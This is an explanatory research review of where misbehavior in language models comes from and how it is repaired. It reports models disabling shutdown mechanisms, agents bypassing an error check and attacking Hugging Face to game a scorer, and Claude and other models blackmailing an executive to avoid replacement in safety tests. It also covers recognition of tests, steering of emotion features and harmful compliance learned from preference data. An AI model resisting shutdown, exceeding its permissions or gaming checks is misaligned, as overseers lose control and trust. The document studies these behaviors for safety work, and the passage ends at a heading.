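The distinction affects which remedy to choose. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it mistook the code for a useless process that was slowing the computer, a filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it may look for a way around the filter, and the developer needs a stronger remedy. The action looks the same in both cases, so investigators have to vary the situation and see how the model's behavior changes.

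In one experiment, models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, even though their instructions said to allow the shutdown. The behavior disappeared when researchers stated that the shutdown instruction took priority over the math problems. Apparently the models had been confused about which instruction mattered more, rather than trying to preserve themselves.

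The results were different for a model called Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to add an automatic error check to some software and save its changes, but the software already contained many errors, so the check blocked the save. In 13% of trials, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, against its instructions. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix. When researchers asked what someone else should do in the same situation, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it had not misunderstood the task. When it could choose how thoroughly others would review its work, it did not favor the narrow review that would have missed the workaround. The researchers concluded that the model was avoiding work, and they found no substantial evidence that it was trying to deceive anyone.

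The Hugging Face agents seem to have acted partly knowingly and partly in confusion. METR found that agents recognized the attack as outside their assignment and joined it anyway. Repeating the assignment would probably not have stopped them, which is a reason to change the rewards. But one agent that had objected to running unauthorized code went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it took for authorization. Training agents on whose instructions to follow is a better remedy for that kind of confusion.

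Many agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. They kept attacking Hugging Face even though they already had what they needed to pass. Correcting this belief might have ended the attack sooner, but the agents would still have been willing to cheat.

Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they act, and that record can be incomplete. Golechha and colleagues found models that reasoned through an honest solution and then cheated without mentioning it. The Hugging Face agents were far more explicit, but METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze their transcripts, which were very long and numbered over a thousand. The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading.

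Cheating may also spread further when a model knows it is cheating. If the model mistakes a loophole for a legitimate shortcut, the reward reinforces a bad programming habit, much as it would with an inoculation prompt. But if the model recognizes in its reasoning that the shortcut is forbidden and uses it anyway, the reward also reinforces breaking rules. Researchers could test this by sorting rewarded cheats by whether the model's reasoning acknowledged breaking a rule, training one copy of a model on each group, and comparing how often the two copies misbehave in other situations.

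## Blackmail in Claude's safety tests: an origin in pre-training and a remedy added later

In 2025 Anthropic reported that in safety tests, its Claude models and those of other companies often blackmailed a person who was about to replace them. Unlike cheating learned through reinforcement learning, which a developer can try to trace to the tasks that rewarded it, the blackmail had no obvious source. Anthropic now attributes it mainly to text from pre-training. The company corrected the behavior by adding new text, without removing the suspected text.

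### The test

The model works as an email assistant at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Its instructions give it a goal to pursue, and it can send emails by itself. It learns from the company's emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. In many runs, the model wrote to Kyle and threatened to tell his wife about the affair if he went ahead with the shutdown.

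The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives rates for five of the sixteen models Anthropic tested. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers built the scenario to put the models under pressure, so these rates don't estimate how often models blackmail people in practice. Anthropic says it has not seen the behavior in actual use.

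Five companies made these five models, so a mistake unique to Anthropic's training is an unlikely explanation. But the companies train on similar internet text with similar methods, and either could be the cause.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, considers two explanations for the blackmail. Post-training (all training after pre-training) might have accidentally rewarded it, or it might have come from the pre-trained model and post-training had failed to discourage it. Anthropic thinks the pre-trained model is largely responsible. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Blame Game*, the company said the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. It added that its post-training at the time "wasn't making it worse" but wasn't making it better either.

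The longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, but in the blackmail test it had an email account and nobody to talk to. The test prompt looks like the opening of a dramatic story about an AI, and in many such stories the AI turns on people.

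Several results fit this proposal. When Anthropic ran a shortened version of its post-training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehavior fell slightly and then leveled off. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often if the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as though safety training had taught it more about how Claude behaves than about how other AIs do. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens (words and parts of words) of stories about well-behaved AIs and kept the rest of the training the same. Misbehavior fell significantly.

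The evidence against post-training as a cause is weaker than it looks. The shortened version concentrated on safety data, so it can't rule out that rewards for something else, such as completing programming tasks, contributed to the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues reject that possibility partly because misbehavior kept falling during reinforcement learning, but that experiment used only tasks meant to make the model harmless.

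The stories show that new text can reduce the misbehavior, but they don't show that the pre-training text caused it. Similarly, lansoprazole prevents ulcers in people who take naproxen, but a lack of lansoprazole doesn't cause those ulcers. A direct test would be to pre-train one model with the suspected text and another without it. Anthropic reports no such experiment on Claude.

### Pre-training with and without text about AI

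In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on much smaller models, with 6.9 billion weights each. They pre-trained four versions on about 550 billion tokens. One version received ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or described evil machines, about 9% of the main collection, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The other two received the ordinary text plus a small share (about 1%) of documents written by language models. These described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

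The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The added documents covered scenarios similar to 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect carried over to them. The table gives the share of answers in which each model chose the bad action.

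| Pre-training text | Questions with similar documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 31% is the best evidence that ordinary text about AI makes models behave worse. The fall can't be attributed specifically to stories about evil AI, because the filter also removed most other discussion of AI.

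The added documents about bad AIs had little effect. The model chose the bad action 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, so it had no real preference for misbehavior. On questions without similar documents, the added text made no difference. The documents about good AIs, however, moved the model far from chance on both sets of questions. The experiment therefore supports Anthropic's remedy much more strongly than the company's explanation of the cause.

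All four models went through the same post-training, and the researchers then tested them with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The model pre-trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. But the model given extra bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which further complicates the account. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in later training. When they added the bad examples only near the end of pre-training, some of the harm lasted through post-training.

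These models are too small to run an email account or plan blackmail, and the researchers could train each version only once. The results show that training text about AI can affect which action a model chooses in a written scenario. It is still an inference that such text explains a 96% blackmail rate in a far larger model.

### Desperation and calm

Whatever caused the blackmail in training, it also has an immediate mechanism inside the model, which Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 emotion words and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the pattern of activations typical of each emotion. The resulting directions are features in the same sense as the toxic persona, and finding them does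 not mean the model feels anything.

The researchers ran the blackmail test on an early, unreleased version of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. The "desperate" feature was active while the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, and again as the model wrote its reply. It peaked when the model noted that it had seven minutes left and chose blackmail.

Without steering, this version blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" feature raised the rate and adding "calm" lowered it, so the features influence the behavior as well as accompanying it. Weakening "nervous" also increased blackmail, as did moderate "anger". With strong "anger", the model instead told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage but would look like an improvement if only blackmail were counted.

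A small independent experiment, *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, found a similar effect in Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model blackmailed in 67% of runs without steering, 13% with steering toward calm and 80% with steering toward desperation. With only 15 to 20 runs per setting, the rise to 80% may amount to two or three extra cases. The fall to 13% is more convincing because every answer remained coherent, but the experiment did not test random directions at the same strength. At twice that strength, steering toward calm eliminated blackmail and left 73% of answers coherent, while steering in random directions made every answer incoherent.

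The same experiment found a second direction, the "decision" direction, that distinguished runs about to end in blackmail from runs that weren't. Given one run of each kind, it identified the blackmail run about 74% of the time. But subtracting it barely changed the blackmail rate, and ablating it from every layer brought the rate to zero only because the model then produced strings of unrelated words. A direction that predicts a behavior may therefore be useless for controlling it. However, the "decision" and "desperate" directions overlapped considerably, and the experimenter steered them at different layers and strengths, so a better-chosen edit to the decision direction might have worked.

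Anthropic reports that Claude's emotion features come from pre-training, while post-training affects when they are active. This is consistent with the blackmail originating in pre-training, but it suggests a broader source than stories about AI, since human characters also turn to blackmail when they are desperate and know someone's secret. If the model learned to connect desperation with blackmail from stories about people, it would still make that connection even if every story about an evil machine were removed from its training data.

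### Reasons worked better than examples

To reduce the misbehavior, Kutasov and colleagues began with the obvious remedy of training on good behavior in similar situations. They measured the average rate of misbehavior in three tests, which offered the model a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%. (The early Sonnet 4.5 had the same rate on a different set of tests, which seems to be a coincidence.)

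The researchers generated scenarios much like the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong. Training on them lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with an added instruction telling the model to think carefully about its role and oppose deception. They deleted the instruction before training, but in these transcripts the model had explained at greater length why the bad action was wrong. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

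The model behaves well in both sets of transcripts, so its actions alone can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. The size of the sets doesn't seem to explain it either, since Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut every set to 8,000 transcripts. An answer that ignores the chance to blackmail Kyle may teach the model little about other temptations, whereas a reason for refusing can apply to all of them.

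The most efficient training data hardly resembled the tests. It consisted of conversations in which the user faces an ethical problem and the model gives advice. For example, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether automatic defenses should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer before training to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%.

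The researchers also trained the model on very well-behaved answers preceded by a prompt telling it to "stop at nothing", which reduced misbehavior further. This is the reverse of inoculation prompting. The ruthless prompt lowers *p*, the starting probability of a good answer in the formula log(*q*/*p*), so training has to shift the model more strongly toward good behavior.

Another remedy used documents instead of conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its general-purpose models to think and behave. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about these principles, along with fictional stories about AIs that follow them. Training a base model on a large collection of these texts, then on ordinary conversations, reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures measure only blackmail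 and come from a different starting model, so they aren't comparable with the fall from 22% to 3%.

Many of the stories show a character setting boundaries, handling self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and have nothing to do with blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of the stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories may work partly by strengthening the "calm" feature or weakening the "desperate" one. Anthropic could check this by measuring both features before and after the training, but it reports no such comparison. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether calm characters matter or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well.

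### What the gains survived

To test whether the improvement would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four copies of a smaller model. One had only general fine-tuning, and the other three had also trained on the constitution documents. Two of those three had trained on additional high-quality conversations as well. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning, and the copies that started out better behaved remained so throughout.

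This is good evidence that the remedy can last through more training, but every task in that training rewarded harmless behavior, so nothing pushed the model back toward blackmail. A harder test would use programming tasks with loopholes, like those that led Anthropic's other model to sabotage and deception. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Tice and colleagues likewise found that good examples in pre-training did not protect their models from emergent misalignment.

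### What a score of zero shows

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5, this is weak evidence that the underlying problem was fixed, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5 had similar training and also almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Kutasov and colleagues had worried that such training would remove the tested behavior without fixing the broader problem.

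Anthropic did not train its later models on those scenarios, so their scores of zero are stronger evidence. But the blackmail test has been public since 2025, and descriptions of it may have entered the pre-training text of newer models, which might then recognize Kyle's affair as part of a known test. Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because both had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the test.

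Recognition matters if it changes behavior, and there is some sign that it does. The Jerusalem Post, citing TechCrunch, reports that models in the original study behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real. Suppose a model recognizes the test in 95% of runs and never blackmails anyone in those. Out of 1,000 runs, only 50 then show what it does when it believes the danger is real. Even if it blackmailed in 5% of such cases, the chance of a perfect score would be

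0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

Without recognition, a model with a 5% blackmail rate would have essentially no chance of getting through 1,000 runs with a perfect score.

The same uncertainty affects the 2025 blackmail results. If a model treats the prompt as the opening of a story, as Kutasov and colleagues suggest, some of the blackmail may have been closer to fiction writing than to self-protection. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by finding a feature that is active when a model recognizes a test, subtracting it and running the test again.

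New tests that no model has read about would also help. Anthropic's automated assessment covers a much wider range of situations than the blackmail test, and the model trained on ethical advice did better on an older version of that assessment than the models trained on test-like scenarios. That result is better evidence of a real repair than the score of zero on the blackmail test. But Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

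### Why add text instead of removing it?

If stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, Anthropic could filter them out of the data before pre-training its next model. Deleting them now can't change a model that is already trained.

Experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering would help less than adding good examples. Their model chose the bad action 31% of the time after filtering, compared with 9% after adding good examples alone. Doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

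A simple calculation shows why adding can be easier than removing. Suppose the pre-training text contains *b* passages in which a cornered AI behaves badly and *g* in which it behaves well, and the model imitates them in proportion. It then behaves badly at the rate

*b* ÷ (*b* + *g*)

If a model simply copied the proportions in its training data, 90 bad passages and 10 good ones would make it misbehave 90% of the time. A filter that removed 80 of the bad passages and none of the good ones would lower the rate only to 50%, because there would still be only 10 good ones. Adding 800 good passages without filtering would lower it to 10%. Real models do more than copy proportions, but any filter that leaves a model with few examples of what a good AI does instead has the same problem.

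Tice and colleagues offer a further reason. In many of the documents they added, the AI considers the bad action and then rejects it. A model that has never read about an AI with a motive to deceive people has also never read about one resisting that motive. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that teaching the reasons for good conduct works better than giving examples of it alone.

The added text made up only about 1% of the training data in these experiments and lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by just 2 to 4 percentage points. But since the web text stays the same, Anthropic has to add its documents again for every model it pre-trains.

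The later training also leaves the finished model able to play the villains it learned in pre-training. Sonnet 4 behaved worse under other names, which suggests that some of its safety training was tied to the character called Claude. After training on the constitution documents, models still answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and the difference persisted even in Opus 4.5. Companies that build products on Claude often rename the assistant, so the blackmail test should be run under many names, including the names of hostile machines in fiction.

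## A harmful behavior in OLMo 2 traced from a feature to its training data

Anthropic blames pre-training text for Claude's blackmail but hasn't reported training a Claude model without that text. Outsiders can't run that experiment because they don't have the data. They can run similar experiments on OLMo 2, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute published its training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved between stages of training). Researchers found a harmful behavior in OLMo 2, used an internal direction to pick out the training examples that might have caused it, and repeated the training without them.

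### Training on preference pairs

After pre-training, OLMo 2 was fine-tuned on sample answers and then went through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labeled "accepted" and the other "rejected". If π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before DPO began, then training tries to increase

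log(π(accepted) ÷ π₀(accepted)) − log(π(rejected) ÷ π₀(rejected))

for every pair, pushing less hard as the gap grows. Unlike reinforcement learning, this needs no separate reward signal, because the labels do that work. If someone labels a harmful answer "accepted" and a refusal "rejected", training makes the harmful answer more likely.

OLMo 2's 378,341 pairs came from an automated process. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and one picked at random from the rest became the rejected one.

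Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, describe a side effect of DPO on the version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights. Before DPO, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests in their test. Afterward, it still refused most of them, but it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire, the company where Aranguri works, gives an extreme example in its own account of the study, also titled *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. The model always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the same request included a limit of 50 words.

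Across 120 real user prompts of this kind, the average rate was about 7.6%. It reached 25% in the larger, 32-billion-weight version. Standard safety tests can easily miss the behavior because they usually present harmful requests without the word limits that ordinary users often add.

### Turning the behavior into a direction

To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri represented both the behavior and the training data as directions in the model's activations:

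1. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that produced a harmful answer only after DPO and only with a formatting instruction.
2. They ran a harmful answer and a refusal to each request through the model from before DPO, and took the average difference in activations, harmful answer minus refusal, as a single direction, *v*.
3. For each training pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted one's in the same way. Call the result *d*.
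4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of *v* and *d*, which is (*v·d*) ÷ (|*v*||*d*|). It is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways.

Steering showed that *v* affects behavior. When the researchers added *v* to the pre-DPO model, compliance rose from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed on those without one.

The content of the top-ranked pairs also suggested that they caused the behavior. Most had a harmful or sexually explicit request with detailed instructions about style, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused. Some requests were fairly mild, such as one for a medieval-sounding insult. In the pairs at the bottom of the ranking, the accepted answers were the refusals, so the dataset included examples that favored compliance and examples that favored refusal.

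None of this proves that the top pairs caused the behavior. The method selects pairs because they resemble the behavior, so the resemblance isn't evidence that they caused it.

### What data attribution estimates

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on image generators, describes this method as exact but says it takes far too much computation for large models. Measuring every example in OLMo 2's preference data this way would take 378,341 training runs, one per example.

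Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They ask how the finished model would change if one training example counted slightly more:

*I*(*z*) = −∇*φ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

- *z* is the training example.
- *φ* is a number that measures the behavior, such as the log probability of a particular bad answer.
- ∇*φ* is the gradient of *φ*, a list showing how *φ* would change if each weight rose slightly. The ᵀ means that it is written as a row, so that the multiplication works.
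- ∇*L*(*z*) is the same kind of list for the model's loss on the example.
- *H*, the Hessian, records how the slope of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the example's push on the weights into the distance they would move before the other examples stopped them.

The minus sign appears because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. A positive score means the example strengthens the behavior. Removing one of *n* examples changes *φ* by about −*I*(*z*) ÷ *n*.

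Suppose a model has a single weight, *θ*, which is also the strength of a harmful trait, so *φ* = *θ*. Its three training examples have values *z* of 0, 1 and 8, and the loss on each is ½(*θ* − *z*)², so training sets *θ* to their average, 3. *H* is 1, so the formula reduces to *I*(*z*) = *z* − 3, and the scores are −3, −2 and 5.

The formula correctly identifies the example at 8 as the harmful one. It predicts that removing it would lower *θ* by 5 ÷ 3, to about 1.33, but retraining on the other two examples gives 0.5. The predicted drop is too small because the formula assumes a tiny change to the data, and this removes a third of it. The error almost disappears when researchers remove one example among hundreds of thousands, but it can return when they remove tens of thousands at once.

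The main obstacle for large models is *H*, which has a row and a column for every weight. With 7 billion weights, it would have about 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every training example. The derivation assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the weights, which is not true of language models.

### Replacing one answer with a concept

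Choosing *φ* is also difficult, because a single bad answer contains many things besides whatever makes it bad. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The standard influence function linked this answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food.

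Their method replaces the single answer with an internal direction by setting *φ* to *v·a*, where *a* is the model's activations on the test text and *v* is a direction for the trait, in this case "evil". The scores estimate how much each training example strengthens the trait. For the same answer about revenge, the most influential training text was about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

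This still requires *H*. Kowal and colleagues show that cheaper methods amount to simplified versions of the same calculation. If one ignores *H* and the way a change in the weights carries over from one text to another, what remains is roughly

*v*·(*a*(training answer) − *a*(model's own answer))

The model's own answer is what it would have written for that prompt before training. Leaving out this answer as well gives the simplest score, *v·a*(training answer). For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to invert *H*, while the two simpler scores took 142 and 57 seconds. The ranking of OLMo 2's pairs uses a similar score, with the rejected answer in place of the model's own.

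Ranking training examples by the simplest score can put those that resemble the behavior above those that cause it. Suppose the training data contains a villain's speech that scores 9 for malice and some bad medical advice that scores 6. The speech ranks higher, but if the model would already have written a villain who scores 9, training on the speech changes very little. If the model's own medical advice would score 1, training on the bad advice pushes that score up by 5. Deleting the speech would therefore barely change the model, even though the speech has the highest malice score in the data.

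In tests on four mixtures of good and bad examples, Kowal and colleagues removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained. Concept Influence was the most reliable method. The scores that take less compute did well when the bad examples were similar to the test questions, as with harmful medical advice. They did badly on wrong answers to school math problems, even though training on those answers can also make a model more malicious.

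On a real collection of conversations, though, the simplest ranking score worked best. A model trained on the 5% of the data ranked safest scored the same on following instructions as one trained on all the data, and its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. The best ranking method seems to depend on the data, which is another reason to check the result by retraining.

### Training OLMo 2 again

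Xiao and Aranguri repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint with altered data. In some runs they removed the highest-ranked pairs, and in others they swapped the labels on those pairs so that the refusal became the accepted answer.

They compared their ranking with three others. The first used LESS, a gradient-based method that is related to influence functions but needs less compute. The second used a language model judge that read both answers and scored how much more toxic the accepted one was. The third was random. The table shows how often the retrained models gave harmful answers on the 120 test prompts. After training on the original data, the rate was 7.6%.

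| How they ranked the pairs | 3,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal direction | 5.1% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Toxicity judge | 3.5% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Gradients | 3.8% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Random | 6.8% | 6.7% | 5.0% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs closest to the internal direction, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%. Removing the same number at random made little difference. This is good evidence that the selected pairs, taken together, caused much of the behavior. OpenAI did not report a similar test for the reward it blamed for the goblins, and Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to run one for the web pages they matched to persona features.

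It doesn't show that each of the 30,000 pairs contributed. Many may have had no effect, and some may have been useful examples of something else. But the removal did not measurably harm the model's math or instruction following, and any increase in refusals of harmless requests was small enough to be due to chance.

Swapping the labels reduced harmful answers by 78%, but some of this reduction probably came from weaker training. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 5.0%. The model did not have this fault before DPO, and reversing 8% of the labels weakens everything the model learns from DPO. Scores on a math test also fell, from 72.5% to between 68% and 70%, whichever ranking the researchers used.

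It is also unclear which ranking is best. The published margins of error reflect the choice of test prompts but not chance differences between training runs. Removing random pairs gave rates from 6.7% to 8.2%, depending on how many the researchers removed, so a difference of about a point may mean little. The internal direction outperformed the judge by less than a point when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, and it did worse than both the judge and the gradients when they removed 3,000. When they swapped 12,000, it did worse than random choice. Its clearer advantage is cost. Once the researchers had the direction, using it to rank all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge.

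### Further upstream

The researchers then looked for the source of these pairs among the 20 models that had written the answers. For each ranking, they found the four models whose accepted answers appeared most often near the top and removed every pair containing an answer from any of them. Harmful answers fell the most, to 1.2%, when the ranking used a variant of the internal direction.

This also removed at least 24% of the data, three times as much as in the earlier test. Each ranking gave a different set of four models, but removing any of these sets lowered the rate to 3.3% or less. Xiao and Aranguri don't report a run that removed four randomly chosen models, so it isn't clear that the selected models contributed more to the behavior than others.

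The grader may also be a cause, since a harmful answer could be labeled "accepted" only if GPT-4o graded it above the other answers. If the rubric gives credit for following instructions, a refusal to write a 50-word insult loses credit for both the insult and the word limit. Changing the rubric might then prevent the fault in future datasets, whereas filtering has to be repeated for each one. Researchers could test this by grading the same answers with a different rubric and training on the new labels.

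### Predicting a fault before training

Xiao and Aranguri also searched without starting from a known behavior. They took random user prompts and random training pairs, computed a direction for each, and grouped the directions that matched. The groups pointed to heavier use of bold type, longer replies to greetings and more compliance with harmful requests. In their paper, they credit this method with uncovering the fault involving formatting instructions. But Goodfire says the researchers first noticed the fault because some user prompts had an unusual format, and it does not claim that grouping alone would have found the fault.

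Goodfire has since tried to predict what a model will learn before training. Counting the topics in the data isn't enough to predict this. Among the directions it detected in an OLMo model's weights, *Watch the Weights* (2025) found three that matched content about the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1% of the training data it sampled, but none that matched political content, which made up 1.7% to 3.7%.

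*Anatomy of Post-Training* instead compares feature activity in accepted and rejected answers. The researchers ran Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used for later OLMo models, through a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had not yet been trained with DPO. They used a sparse autoencoder to find which groups of features were more active in the accepted answers. They predicted that DPO would strengthen these features, then ran the training to check.

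The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed, or 58% when they were made for particular kinds of prompt. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so these figures are weaker evidence of how the model would behave on prompts from other sources. They measure changes in features rather than in behavior.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that DPO on Dolci made models more likely to accept harmful requests presented as fiction, such as a thriller writer's question about illegally modifying a handgun. Correcting the training signal restored the refusals. The model also learned to give more links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented, and to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics. General tests of sycophancy missed the praise because it was confined to such questions. The researchers knew which examples caused these two faults,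 but their repairs only partly worked.

They also planted a fault by adding goblins to 5% of the data, which made the model mention goblins in about half its answers on one set of tests. Their interventions greatly reduced these mentions. But in the experiment the paper describes, they built the goblin direction from examples written for that purpose, so the result shows only that they could suppress a fault they already knew about, which is easier than discovering one.

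Goodfire is building these methods into Silico, a platform it offers to companies that train models, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Dolci is public, so other researchers could repeat the predictions on it or, better, on a dataset Goodfire has not used.

### When reading activations did not help

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from Anthropic and its fellowship program. It introduces CHIVE, a system that finds odd behavior in a model's answers and investigates it by editing the prompt.

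In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short piece of code that produces random numbers. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", but with a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2 it could return numbers up to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names were evidently a cause.

Karvonen and colleagues then gave other AI agents the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described activations in ordinary language or answered questions about them. The agents with tools did no better than those that only read the conversation. The result was the same with a second target model, with agents from three companies,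 and after an overnight attempt to find better ways to use the tools.

The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behavior, but the agent could already see both in the conversation. It needed the connection between them. For edits that changed the behavior, one tool's output included an explicit description of that connection in only 0.6% of cases.

The study tests whether reading activations helps to predict the effect of changing a prompt. It excludes steering and ablation because an agent that can intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. It also does not test data attribution, since all the explanations concern the prompt rather than the training data. CHIVE's agents had no earlier checkpoint for comparison, whereas the OLMo 2 study built its direction from answers given before and after DPO.

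So the two studies don't contradict each other. OLMo 2 gave harmful answers less often after researchers retrained it on altered data, and that result doesn't depend on anyone being able to interpret the activations. CHIVE casts more doubt on a weaker argument, that a feature explains a bad answer because it was active when the model gave it. Karvonen and colleagues say that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence, although Anthropic uses such tools to assess its models. They also note that most of CHIVE's cases are simple mistakes or odd choices, and that the tools may work better on more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader.

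They raise a similar doubt about using the tools to suggest causes to test later. In one published case, a model answered English prompts in Russian. A tool led researchers to faulty fine-tuning data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behavior alone.

The OLMo 2 study also ranked the training pairs with a toxicity judge, which read their text and had no access to activations. Removing 30,000 pairs based on the judge's ranking left 3.6% harmful answers, compared with 2.9% using the internal direction's ranking. For a fault as easy to recognize in the text as compliance with a harmful request, the activations may have made the search cheaper but not much more accurate.

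## Do fixes last? Suppression after training and filtering before it

Xiao and Aranguri could repeat a stage of OLMo 2's training without the examples that seemed to cause its fault. Developers who find a fault late often choose a cheaper fix, training the finished model a little more on examples of good behavior until the bad answers stop. The fault may return when they or their customers later train the model again for other purposes. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving models a fault on purpose, suppressing it in several ways and then training the models further.

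### Two faults and two kinds of further training

One fault was following misleading hints. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller Qwen3-4B, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Most questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a professor had chosen it or a snippet of what looked like the grader's code, and the training answers followed the hint. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly without a hint and counted how often a hint made it switch to the wrong option. GPT-OSS switched 26.1% of the time before this training and 70.3% of the time after it.

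The other fault was emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, GPT-OSS gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 29.5% of the time.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS on 1,000 questions with misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the correct answer. The insecure-code model misbehaved without any such cue, so they fine-tuned it on 500 general questions about safety and ethics, with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. This ordinary fine-tuning worked well at first. Hint-following fell to 5.9% in GPT-OSS, and misalignment fell to 3.83% in the insecure-code model.

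In one of two experiments, the researchers then trained the repaired models further on the same bad examples that had created the fault. After 2,000 examples, hint-following had risen to 35.5% and misalignment to 7.21%. Misalignment reached 14.82% after 18,000 examples, which were the original 6,000 repeated three times.

The other experiment used 6,000 worked solutions to math and programming problems, unrelated to either fault. Hint-following still rose, from 5.9% to 11.1%, but misalignment in the insecure-code model fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.

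### The first few words of an answer

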